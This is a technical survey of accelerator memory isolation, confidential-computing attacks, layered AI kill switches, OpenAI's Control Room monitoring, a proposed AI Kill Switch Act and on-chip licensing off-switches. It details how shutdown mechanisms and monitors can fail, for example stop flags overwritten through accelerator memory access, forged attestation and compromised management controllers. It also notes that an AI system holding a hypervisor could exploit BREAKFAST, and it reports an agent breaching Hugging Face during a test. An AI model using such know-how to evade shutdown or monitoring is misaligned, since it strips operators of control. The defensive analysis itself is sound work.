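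Accelerators that share cached address translations can lose the isolation that separate page tables provide. If a cached translation doesn't record which accelerators may use it, one accelerator could use a translation that the IOMMU looked up for another. The NPUs in *Speed Kills* had the same fault in their shared page table. *ShareMMU* (2026) proposes an IOMMU that lets even mutually untrusted accelerators reuse translations safely. It slowed the system by 1.66 per cent relative to an unprotected one. Two earlier designs, Border Control and CryptoMMU, had overheads of 32 and 17 per cent, which may have discouraged designers from protecting these caches.

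A shared cache can also leak information through timing. If one task's translations push out another's, the second task slows down, and that slowdown can reveal something about the first task's memory use. *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) lists earlier attacks of this type on IOMMUs. A version of ShareMMU that resists them has about 2.82 per cent overhead.

At least one commercial product shares a cache in this way. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a GPU into instances with separate processing units and memory, but all the instances share the last level of translation cache, according to *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024). The paper examines the effect on speed and does not demonstrate an attack. CapChecker, sNPU, TZ-LLM, FlexServe and WADJET all exclude timing leaks from the threats they address, so a chip could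 use any of them and still reveal one task's pattern of memory use to another.

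## Encrypted isolation for accelerators in data centres

CapChecker and an ordinary IOMMU both depend on the kernel to set correct access rules. A company that rents a cloud GPU may not want to trust the kernel, because the cloud provider controls the machine's software and can change those rules. Confidential computing removes the need for that trust by running the customer's work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. Phones can already assign an NPU to a TEE, but a data-centre version also has to protect a separate GPU and the link to it.

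On servers, the protected area is usually a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version (TDX), AMD's (SEV-SNP) and Arm's (CCA) all keep the machine's memory out of reach of the hypervisor, the software that runs and schedules virtual machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, which found that 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were testing it.

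Protecting the processor's memory isn't enough for AI, because the model and its working data end up in the GPU. Processor TEEs also block devices from protected memory by default, so a GPU can't fetch its data in the usual way.

### How a GPU joins the protected area

Attestation gives customers evidence that a GPU is a genuine chip running approved firmware before they send it anything secret. NVIDIA's H100 contains a secret key that software can't change. As the GPU starts, it calculates a hash of its firmware (a short number that changes if the firmware does) and signs the hash. A verifier, such as NVIDIA's remote attestation service, checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and compares the hash with the one for the approved version. If the hashes differ, the customer sends no data.

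The virtual machine and the GPU then agree on an encryption key, although everything they send each other passes through hardware that the cloud provider controls. Diffie-Hellman key exchange is a standard way to do this. In a toy example, both sides publicly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. The GPU secretly picks 4, divides 3⁴ by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 13. The virtual machine secretly picks 7, divides 3⁷ by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 11. The GPU then raises 11 to the power 4, and the virtual machine raises 13 to the power 7. When they divide by 17, both get a remainder of 4, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper sees only 3, 17, 13 and 11. Real exchanges use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the secrets. The GPU also has to sign its message, or the provider could substitute its own message and agree on a separate key with each side.

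Data can now cross the PCIe link encrypted. Each message carries a code that reveals any change and a number that prevents old messages from being replayed. The GPU decrypts the data into a protected region of its own memory, and a hardware firewall blocks outside requests for that region. The hypervisor can still send such requests, but the firewall blocks them even if the hypervisor changes the host's page tables.

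Inside the H100, the data are no longer encrypted. In *SoK*, a 2026 study of 51 accelerator TEE designs, Wang, Huang and colleagues consider the physical risk minimal because the H100's high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the processor. GPUs with separate memory chips on the circuit board are easier to probe and would need to encrypt their memory. Leaving memory unencrypted also avoids slowing the GPU as it constantly rereads a model's weights.

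### The limits of attestation

Few accelerators can do all of this. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 44 accelerators researchers had used in TEE designs had no support for attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had deployed a complete system. Without one, a cloud provider could substitute a fake or modified accelerator and the customer would have no reliable way to detect it.

Most designs, including 42 of the 51 in the study, also depend on a TEE in the processor. In 2025, researchers broke Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines with an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on those virtual machines as its starting point for trust, so the researchers did not have to find a fault in the GPU.

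A genuine attestation report can also come from the wrong machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted internet connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker could let a customer verify a legitimate server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected real services, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

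### Staging buffers and direct access

Data can move between a confidential virtual machine and an accelerator in two main ways. The older method, which the H100 uses, relies on a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary memory that the device can reach. The virtual machine encrypts its data and copies them into the buffer, and the accelerator fetches and decrypts them. Results return the same way. The hypervisor can read the buffer, but the data in it are encrypted.

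The newer approach lets an authenticated device read and write the virtual machine's protected memory directly. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), from the industry group behind PCIe, specifies how. A security manager on the device works with trusted software on the processor to assign the device, or part of it, to one virtual machine. The PCIe hardware encrypts the traffic between the device and the processor.

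Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, in *ACAI* (2024), count the work for one transfer under each approach, using their own design as the example of direct access:

| Work per transfer | Staging buffer | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the data | 3 | 1 |
| Encryption or decryption steps in software | 2 | 0 |
| Encryption or decryption steps in hardware | 2 | 2 |

Copying a 140-gigabyte model three times would mean moving 420 gigabytes instead of 140. But direct access brings back the original danger of DMA, because the device can again reach memory that holds unencrypted secrets. A mistake in the device's page table could then expose the virtual machine's own memory, whereas a staging buffer would limit the exposure to encrypted data. Trusted software therefore has to control the table or check every change the hypervisor makes to it.

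Intel's TDX Connect, AMD's SEV-TIO and Arm's RME-DA all follow the TDISP approach. Intel's version has reached products, and *Intel Product Security Center Advisories for December 09, 2025* (2025) includes an advisory for Xeon 6 processors with TDX Connect. Intel (2026) promotes the feature as "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. Besides a processor with this support, a customer also needs an accelerator with a compatible security manager.

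### Two research designs

ACAI, from ETH Zurich, extends Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) to support direct memory access by accelerators. CCA divides memory into four worlds, and confidential virtual machines run in the realm world. It checks every memory request against a table that records which world each page belongs to. The table can keep ordinary devices out of the realm world, but it doesn't separate one confidential virtual machine's devices from another's. ACAI therefore assigns each accelerator to a single virtual machine after attestation, and lets it access only a memory region that the two share.

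ACAI also has trusted software keep the virtual machine's page table and the accelerator's page table synchronised. Otherwise, if a virtual machine's buffer were in physical page 900, the hypervisor could change the accelerator's table so that the same address led to page 1,300. The virtual machine and the accelerator would then be working on different memory, and the accelerator might read data chosen by an attacker. ACAI also forbids any page in a protected region from appearing in two accelerators' tables.

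The design needs no changes to hardware that supports CCA. It added an average of 43.5 per cent to running time with a GPU and 12.1 per cent with an FPGA, compared with running without any protection. Processors with CCA were not yet available, so these figures are estimates from a simulator and an older Arm board.

*GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2025) requires trust only in the NPU, with no need for a TEE in the processor. The system uses modified firmware and supporting software for Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre chip. Because the company that owns the model and the customer who owns the data may not trust each other, each sets up its own encrypted channel to the NPU. Before a job starts, the NPU removes the host's access to the memory that the job will use, and only then decrypts the model and data. It encrypts the results before restoring the host's access.

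Closing off the memory doesn't protect against a malicious job. A simple matrix multiplication has three tasks: copy the inputs to the NPU, multiply them, and copy the result back. A malicious host could add a fourth that copies the model's weights into the host's memory. GuardAIn checks the whole list of tasks before running any of them, much as WADJET checks a complete list of register writes.

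GuardAIn added little overhead. Inference took 0.91 per cent longer for a language model with 125 million parameters and 0.028 per cent longer for one with 8 billion. Training a small language model took 0.16 per cent longer. Most of the extra work happens at the beginning and end of a job, which probably explains why the larger model slowed by a smaller percentage. The main drawback is reduced flexibility, because only one customer can use each NPU at a time. Dhar and colleagues argue that large language models fill most of an accelerator's memory anyway.

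### Why the overheads differ so much

Wang and colleagues sort the 51 designs by where the main controls are. Sixteen put them on the processor's side, as ACAI does, and 31 put them on or beside the accelerator, as GuardAIn and the H100 do. The other four, including the three commercial TDISP designs, divide them between the two.

The study also simulated an NPU that encrypts its own memory, running language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. Security work added an overhead of 48 to 73 per cent before the first token and 40 to 45 per cent while the model generated the rest. Much of this overhead arose because processors protect memory in 64-byte blocks, while accelerators move kilobytes or megabytes at once. The accelerator therefore has to fetch and check many security records for each transfer.

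These figures would be a misleading estimate for NVIDIA's confidential mode, because the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory. The mode's extra work is mostly in moving data across the PCIe link. Sridhara and colleagues cite a bandwidth of 4 Gbps for an early combination of NVIDIA GPUs and AMD confidential virtual machines, less than a tenth of what a PCIe 5.0 link can carry. That would make loading a large model slow, but once the weights are in GPU memory, a chatbot sends little more than text across the link, so generation should slow down much less. Programs that constantly move data between the host and the GPU would slow down more.

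The 4 Gbps figure is too old to describe current systems, and there are still few good measurements for today's largest models. Forough and colleagues list the overhead of GPU TEEs for models of that size among six open research problems.

### DDRop and old data

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed an attack on the memory encryption used by Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. They built a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module and drops selected writes (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). The old encrypted data stay in memory, and the processor later decrypts them as if they were new.

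The processor can check that data are properly encrypted, but not that they are the latest version. Intel and AMD left out this freshness check so that encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

On Intel TDX, the researchers made the processor keep old contents in a page table that trusted firmware had tried to clear, which gave a virtual machine they controlled access to other physical memory. They could switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory, or make their own virtual machine pass attestation as someone else's trusted software. TDX's stronger integrity mode blocks the debug attack but not the forged attestation.

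The attacker must already control the server's hypervisor and firmware settings, and needs brief physical access once to install the board, whose parts cost $159. A dishonest technician or someone who intercepted the server during delivery could install it. After that, the attacker can work entirely through software.

The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had already excluded attacks of this type from what their products promise to stop. When the TEE.fail attack used a similar board in 2025 to read encrypted memory, Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope. AMD also said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan any mitigations. That position is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers need not trust the cloud provider, whose staff have physical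 access to the machines.

### BREAKFAST and AMD's security processor

BREAKFAST needs no added hardware. AMD's server chips contain a small security processor that sets up the protections for confidential virtual machines. It also performs some operations for the hypervisor, such as moving a virtual machine's memory, because SEV-SNP prevents the hypervisor from doing them itself. The security processor has the highest privileges on the chip, which makes it an attractive target for attackers who want to trick it into acting on their behalf.

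In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor could change which part of the chip responded to a particular address. The security processor checked the addresses in a request and treated them as ordinary memory, but the chip's internal network delivered the writes to control hardware. Those writes carried the security processor's privileges, so the control hardware accepted them. Similarly, Hardy's compiler used its own privileges to overwrite a billing file that a user had named as the output file.

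The researchers used this to turn off the IOMMU's protection for confidential virtual machines. Devices under the hypervisor's control could then read and change the virtual machines' memory by DMA. The attack worked on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors and took between 1 and 25 milliseconds. The researchers could use it to forge attestation and enable debug mode on a victim's virtual machine.

An attacker needs administrator control of the host, which SEV-SNP is meant to withstand. AMD accepted that the attack was in scope, according to the researchers' project page, *BreakFAST* (2026). The researchers reported the attack in September 2025 and kept it private until May 2026, when AMD (2026) announced firmware fixes.

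The updates have not ended this line of attack. XCA's *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes another software-only method that redirects the security processor's memory requests, this time to a device the attacker controls. The security processor's startup checks pass even though essential protections are missing. Intel also disclosed critical flaws in TDX software in November, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*.

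### Who is protected from whom

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from the programs that run on it. Confidential computing protects a program from the machine's owner. The published threat models, which state what attackers a design should withstand, make this clear:

| Design | Attacker it should withstand | What it protects | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAI | Cloud provider, hypervisor and other customers | Secrecy and integrity of the virtual machine and its accelerator work | The provider denying service; timing and similar leaks, which it leaves to other defences |
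| GuardAIn | Everything on the host outside the NPU | Secrecy and integrity of the model and data | Denial of service; side channels |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Secrecy and integrity of the virtual machine | Physical attacks on the memory bus; side channels |

Wang and colleagues define the general goals of accelerator TEEs as confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. These goals do not include availability, a guarantee that the work keeps running, so an owner can refuse to schedule a confidential virtual machine or cut the server's power without breaking any of the design's guarantees. ACAI also aims to prevent virtual machines from denying service to the cloud provider, which helps the owner take back the server.

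Some ways of stopping a workload may still fail. Wang and colleagues count ending a task early as an attack, because a hostile host could do it by tampering with the accelerator's driver or registers. Several designs block that tampering. In ACAI, only the virtual machine that owns an accelerator may configure it. A kill switch that sends the GPU a stop command from the host could therefore be blocked, although stopping the whole virtual machine would still work. This is an inference from the access rules, since neither paper tests a kill switch.

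The owner's view of the workload is much more restricted, because host software can't read the model, the prompts or the results. It can't tell by inspecting memory whether a customer is running a medical chatbot or planning a cyberattack. The owner can still see how much power and network capacity the machine uses, and some information also leaks through timing. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to research of the same name, acknowledges that shared hardware may let a host infer data from a confidential virtual machine, but says careful programming can prevent this. These leaks are a poor basis for oversight, because customers with something to hide have the most reason to close them.

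An owner could instead agree to run only virtual machines whose attestation matches approved software. On AMD's system, the basic measurement covers what the virtual machine contained when it started. If the approved software later downloads an encrypted model, the attestation report won't identify that model. The owner would have to trust the approved software to check and report what it loads.

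Attestation could also let an outside inspector verify what an AI developer is running. But a developer that owns its data centre has all the access that DDRop and BREAKFAST require, and might have a motive to forge the report. Vendors who exclude physical attacks are excluding some of the most likely attacks in that situation. BREAKFAST, however, needs only software, so an AI system that had gained control of the hypervisor on a server without AMD's update would, in principle, have enough access to use it.

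## What a software kill switch depends on

A cloud provider can shut down a confidential virtual machine without being able to read it, if the order to stop reaches a component that can carry it out. Every kill switch has to store its order somewhere, whether as a value in memory, a database entry or the position of a physical switch, and some component has to act on it. If the workload, or an accelerator working for it, can write to that location, it may overwrite the order before it takes effect.

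### Six places to stop a workload

The highest layer is credentials, the digital keys that let a program use a model or a group of accelerators. An operator can revoke them without touching the machine. On the machine, the kernel can end the process, and the driver can tear down the process's job queue. A reset returns the accelerator to its starting state.

The two lowest layers don't need the operating system. Most servers have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main circuit board that can turn the server's power off. It is out-of-band, meaning an operator can reach it without the main processor or operating system. Finally, a person can open a circuit breaker or pull out a network cable.

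| Layer | Where the order and its state are kept | What can write there | What the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | A record on an access server, often with cached copies elsewhere | The server's software and administrators, and anything that controls the machines with the copies | The access server, and every component that should check with it |
| End the process | The kernel's records in main memory | The kernel, and any device that can reach that memory | The kernel, and the IOMMU settings that restrict devices |
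| Tear down the work queue | The driver's records and the queue itself, in main memory or the accelerator's memory | The driver, the accelerator's firmware and, for some queues, the application | The driver and the firmware |
| Reset the device | Control registers on the device or the link to it | The kernel and, on some machines, the management controller | The reset circuit, and the firmware that runs afterwards |
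| Cut power through the management controller | The controller's own memory and a power-control signal | The controller's firmware and administrators and, on some servers, software on the host | The controller's firmware, accounts and network |
| Cut power or network physically | The position of a switch or cable | People who can reach it | Those people, and the absence of a second supply or link |

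Direct memory access matters most in the second and third rows, because an accelerator may be able to reach the memory where the kernel and driver keep their records. Revoked credentials are usually on a different machine, which is safer, but the component that checks them may run on the same machine as the workload.

Shutdown methods at lower layers depend on less software but disrupt more users who aren't the target. Revoking a credential can stop one user, while opening a circuit breaker may stop every customer on a rack of servers. Cutting the network connection leaves the chips running but prevents them from sending results outside.

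### Why ending a process may leave the accelerator running

To end a process, the kernel stops running its code on the processor, takes back its memory and closes the devices it had open. The accelerator has its own queue of commands and fetches its own data, so it can keep working after the process's code stops. Closing the device prompts the driver to clean up, but the accelerator stops before finishing its queued commands only if the driver or the hardware halts it.

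Suppose an application has queued 200 jobs on an accelerator, each taking 20 milliseconds. If the kernel ends the process after the first job, 3.98 seconds of work remain in the queue. A good driver will remove the queue within a fraction of that time, but the accelerator may still have to finish or abandon the job it has started. Drivers usually send the hardware a pause request and reset it if it doesn't respond in time. Windows waits two seconds by default before resetting an unresponsive GPU.

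Memory transfers can also outlast the process. A device sends a write over PCIe without waiting for a reply, so one may still be in transit when the driver halts the job. If the kernel has already given the memory to another program, the late write will damage that program's data. The driver must therefore make sure transfers have finished before the kernel reuses the memory. Even a very short delay can matter, since one version of the GPUThor attack finished before the GPU had stopped.

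If a process is waiting inside the driver for a device that has stopped responding, Linux may be unable to end it until the wait is over. Data-centre software can also restart a process that the operator has just ended. Large AI jobs run on many machines, and hardware fails often enough that schedulers replace failed processes automatically. A scheduler treats a deliberate stop as another failure unless the operator has told it to cancel the job.

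A similar problem exists when a model acts through other software. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, explains what to do when its monitoring blocks a request. The application receives an error, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived. The developer's code should then stop sending actions from that conversation and should not retry automatically. OpenAI can refuse to generate more output, but it can't recall a command the application has already sent to someone else's server.

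### A sound order of steps

To stop a suspect workload and reuse the machine safely, an operator needs to combine several layers of protection in a specific order, because each one prevents something that could undo a later one.

1. **Block new work.** The operator cancels the job in the scheduler and revokes its credentials, and the driver closes the queue to new commands. If the application can start work through a doorbell register, the kernel also removes its access to that register. Without this step, the accelerator could receive a new job immediately after a reset.

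2. **Disable the device's memory access.** PCIe devices have a setting that tells them to stop sending memory requests, but it works only if the device applies it correctly. The kernel should also block the device in the IOMMU, which is outside the device and doesn't need its cooperation. The running job will probably fail at this point, which is acceptable because a reset is coming.

3. **Flush cached permissions.** The IOMMU may still hold old translations, so the kernel tells it to discard them and waits for confirmation. It also waits for requests that the IOMMU has already accepted to reach memory. Flushing before step 2 would achieve little, because the device's next request could load the same translation again. If the device keeps its own translations through ATS, the kernel has to turn that feature off too.

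4. **Reset the device.** This clears its queues, registers and running programs. The kernel keeps the IOMMU block in place until the device has restarted and its firmware has passed whatever checks are available. A reset does not necessarily erase the accelerator's memory, and it won't remove malicious firmware from permanent storage.

5. **Confirm from outside.** The operator checks the machine's power use and network traffic with equipment that the machine can't alter. A busy accelerator uses far more power than an idle one. The machine's own report is weaker evidence, as the motherboards that wrongly reported DMA protection as active showed.

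After step 3, the kernel can safely give the accelerator's old buffers to another program. Page 900, which held the NPU's output in the earlier example, could then hold a private message that the NPU can't read.

Step 2 should cut off the whole device at once. If a 140-gigabyte model were in main memory, mapped in 4-kilobyte pages, removing its translations one at a time would take 37 to 85 seconds at the speeds Rajapaksha and colleagues measured. Software can instead make an IOMMU block everything from one device by changing a single entry and then doing one flush for that device.

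These steps confine a discrete GPU before stopping it. The IOMMU doesn't cover the GPU's own memory, so a model stored there can keep running until the reset. If a server's GPUs exchange data over dedicated links, or its network cards read GPU memory directly, the operator has to close those routes as well.

The sequence also assumes that the kernel is still trustworthy, since the kernel carries out most of it. If an attacker may have taken over the kernel, the operator should block new work from other machines and then cut the power immediately. This loses any unsaved work, but the operator could not rely on a compromised kernel to carry out an orderly shutdown.

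### A stop flag and a separate wire

The simplest software kill switch is a stop flag, a value in memory that a program checks as it runs, perhaps before generating each token. The program continues if the value is 0, and saves its work and exits if it is 1. Checking the flag takes almost no computing time, and a flag can stop one user's conversation while thousands of others continue.

A stop flag in shared memory works only if the program keeps checking it, and a program that has crashed or been modified may not. The flag also depends on the protection of its memory page. The kernel can make that page read-only for the workload, but this restriction applies only to the CPU. On an NPU with one shared page table and a flat mapping, any NPU job may be able to write to the same page. Changing a single bit is enough to change the stop order, so the design needs to exclude that page from every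 accelerator's page table.

A separate wire from a switch or controller to the accelerator's reset pin or power supply avoids this problem. The wire has no memory address, so no memory request can reach it, and it works even if all the software has stopped responding. However, using it stops everything on the chip and loses unsaved work, and someone has to install it. If a networked computer operates the wire, the operator also has to trust that computer.

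Designers can make a software switch safer by replacing a stop flag, which leaves the workload running if the order gets lost, with an expiring permit, which lets the workload continue only while the permit is renewed. Suppose a permit lasts 60 seconds and the operator renews it every 20. If the operator decides to stop the workload, it will end 40 to 60 seconds later, even if no further message gets through. Two missed renewals in a row won't interrupt a legitimate job, but a longer network failure will. A shorter permit stops the workload sooner but causes more accidental stops.

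The permit must be hard to forge, and something outside the workload's control must enforce it. WADJET's gate does this for individual jobs, and some proposals put the check inside the chip. An operator can use a flag for routine stops, and the wire only if the flag has no effect within a set time.

### From broken permissions to broken kill switches

None of the attacks described so far defeated a deployed AI kill switch through an accelerator's memory access. The danger to kill switches is inferred from attacks on permissions.

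Attacks through an accelerator's direct memory access could very likely defeat a kill switch that relies entirely on the operating system of the machine it is meant to stop. GPUBreach gained the root access that an attacker would need to disable such a switch. On the edge devices in *Speed Kills*, the attack could reach the memory of other programs, possibly including one that supervises the workload.

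The threat from direct memory access is much weaker for a kill switch on another machine or a physical power cut. None of these attacks gave the accelerator control of a circuit breaker. Most of them also relied on human researchers who spent months studying the hardware, and some needed a separate flaw or days of access to the same card. An AI workload would have to find and use such a weakness itself, or already be under the control of someone who could. Current models are good at finding software flaws, so relying on this difficulty alone would be unwise.

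### Evidence from below the operating system

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium and NVIDIA published a demonstration of an attack on the layers beneath an AI model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the attack made chatbots give users faulty and dangerous answers.

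The accompanying report lists what a running model depends on, including firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, with its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target. In the report's example, tampering could make a coding model slightly more likely to weaken security checks or choose an unsafe software component. An operator could easily mistake that for an ordinary error.

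Eclypsium sells products that protect this kind of infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the risk. NVIDIA's participation makes the demonstration more persuasive because NVIDIA has less to gain from publicising weaknesses in systems built around its chips.

The demonstration concerned a model's answers rather than its shutdown, but it bears on kill switches because someone has to decide to use one. If the tools that monitor a model can't detect a compromise beneath the operating system, they may never raise an alarm, and even a reliable kill switch would go unused. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites GPU memory attacks, firmware bypasses and counterfeit chips as reasons AI security can't stop at software. Monitoring and shutdown controls depend on hardware in the same way.

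Management controllers can be used both to stop a server and to attack it. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators can use them to reconfigure servers, monitor hardware and update firmware even when the servers are off. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in data centres and built nine working exploits. They warn that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

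An attacker with that access could turn off thousands of servers at once. A compromised controller might also fail to carry out a genuine order, or report that a server is off when it is still running. A controller used for a kill switch should therefore have its own restricted network and up-to-date firmware. Many servers also let the host send commands to the controller over an internal connection, which makes setup convenient but leaves the controller less independent of the host. The operator should limit what the host can do over that connection, and measure power outside the server.

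### How OpenAI halts a research job

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, is one of the most detailed public accounts of a working AI kill switch. It describes a central system that tracks models running across the company's research infrastructure. The system covers sampling from AI agents for training and evaluation, data processing and other research jobs. It can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

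*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how OpenAI's Control Room system stops a job. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model under development. Depending on the risk, they can raise an alert or pause the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated. The next time the job requests output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request.

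The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions. Linux's lazy mode for the IOMMU makes the same trade-off, but its maximum delay is about 3,500 times shorter. In 35 seconds, a 70-billion-parameter model on one B200 could generate about 2,000 tokens in a single conversation, enough for an AI agent to issue many commands. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

Control Room also works like an expiring permit. If it fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the inference engine denies affected requests until Control Room is working again. This is a sensible choice for research, where an accidental stop wastes money but doesn't cut off the public. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services use a more centralised design and have separate ways to withdraw a model.

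This is a form of credential revocation, one of the six layers. It stops output by refusing the next request, and the published account doesn't describe resetting the accelerator or cutting its power. Refusing requests is targeted, because other jobs can keep using the same chips. But the inference engine has to make the check correctly every time. If an attacker controlled the machine running the engine, the operator would need a lower layer to be sure the output stopped.

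The time taken to notice a problem may matter more than the 35-second halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff can't clear the flag in that time. If detection and review took the full half hour, the halt would be only about 2 per cent of the total delay. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it watches, so checking faster or more thoroughly could be expensive.

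Some stops happen automatically, without staff action. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic rule suits this case because a connection that should not exist is easier to recognise than suspicious reasoning.

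### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

H.R. 9917, a bill in the United States House of Representatives, would require some form of kill switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends; otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

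The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in Lieu's draft of 13 July, applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company operating the system must also offer it to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

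- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version. This part of the bill is useful because an operator may hesitate to use a switch that would also disable a hospital or a power company.

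After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take any of the four actions. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, a system hiding its actions from a shutdown mechanism, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

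The bill does not specify the layer at which a stop must work. Refusing requests, as Control Room does, would probably count as stopping inference, even if the accelerators kept running. The bill also sets no maximum delay and does not require the mechanism to be independent of the operating system. The department could settle these points in its binding rules, but its voluntary technical standards for shutdowns would not be due until three months after those rules, 180 days after the bill became law.

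Its requirements for checking a shutdown are stronger. The company must confirm that it has carried out an order, and the department must then verify this through an audit, telemetry (data the system sends automatically), an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An inspection or an outside power measurement would be better evidence than telemetry from a machine that may be compromised.

The company must also preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which an immediate power cut could prevent. A finished model's weights are normally saved in storage, but during training the newest weights may exist only in the accelerators' memory. If isolating the machines is enough to contain the danger, an operator could do that and leave them powered until investigators have copied what they need.

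Two exclusions narrow the bill. Its definition of an incident covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the event that drew attention to it, whereas Control Room is aimed at this kind of research work.

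Under the other exclusion, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This protects companies that find and repair honest mistakes. But a driver flaw like the one in GPUBreach could make a kill switch unreliable for years before anyone discovered it, and the bill requires no regular test that would reveal it.

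## Kill switches and throttles built into the chip

The AI Kill Switch Act would let companies rely on software to stop a model, but software is no safeguard against an attacker who controls the operating system or the driver. Some researchers therefore want to build the switch into the accelerator's own circuits. A counter or setting inside a chip doesn't need a memory address, and without one, direct memory access can't reach it, just as it can't reach the separate wire to a reset pin.

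Even when a kill switch is built into the chip, someone has to be able to send the order to stop, and the order has to reach the chip. Some designs stop the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run, while others let it run until a stop order arrives.

### Chip licences

Proposals for off-switches in AI chips stem largely from export controls. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro describes plans from two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Under RAND's plan for "offline licensing", a chip could do a fixed number of calculations before it needed a new licence from its manufacturer or another party, such as the US government. Castro gives the example of an Indian company that buys 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs and resells them to a Chinese firm. NVIDIA or the US government could then make the chips useless by refusing further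 licences.

A licence of this kind expires after a set number of calculations instead of a set length of time. It suits smuggled chips because nobody can reliably send a stop order to an offline chip in an unknown place. CNAS's proposal would also let the licensing body refuse licences to operators who did not report how they used their chips. RAND's other proposal, "fixed set", is narrower. It would restrict communication between chips, so that a buyer could not combine thousands of gaming GPUs into a supercomputer.

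The quickest way to introduce licences would be through new firmware for existing chips. A chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware when it starts, but Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an attacker with physical access can sometimes make it accept firmware the manufacturer didn't sign. That firmware could leave out the licence check.

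### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes replacing the single check with thousands. Each would be in its own "security block", a small circuit that also does some minor but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. A block without a current licence stops doing its part, and the chip's results become useless. The blocks work independently, and each renews its licence in four steps:

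1. **Random challenge.** The block generates a 128-bit random number from electrical noise. The chip collects these numbers from all its blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
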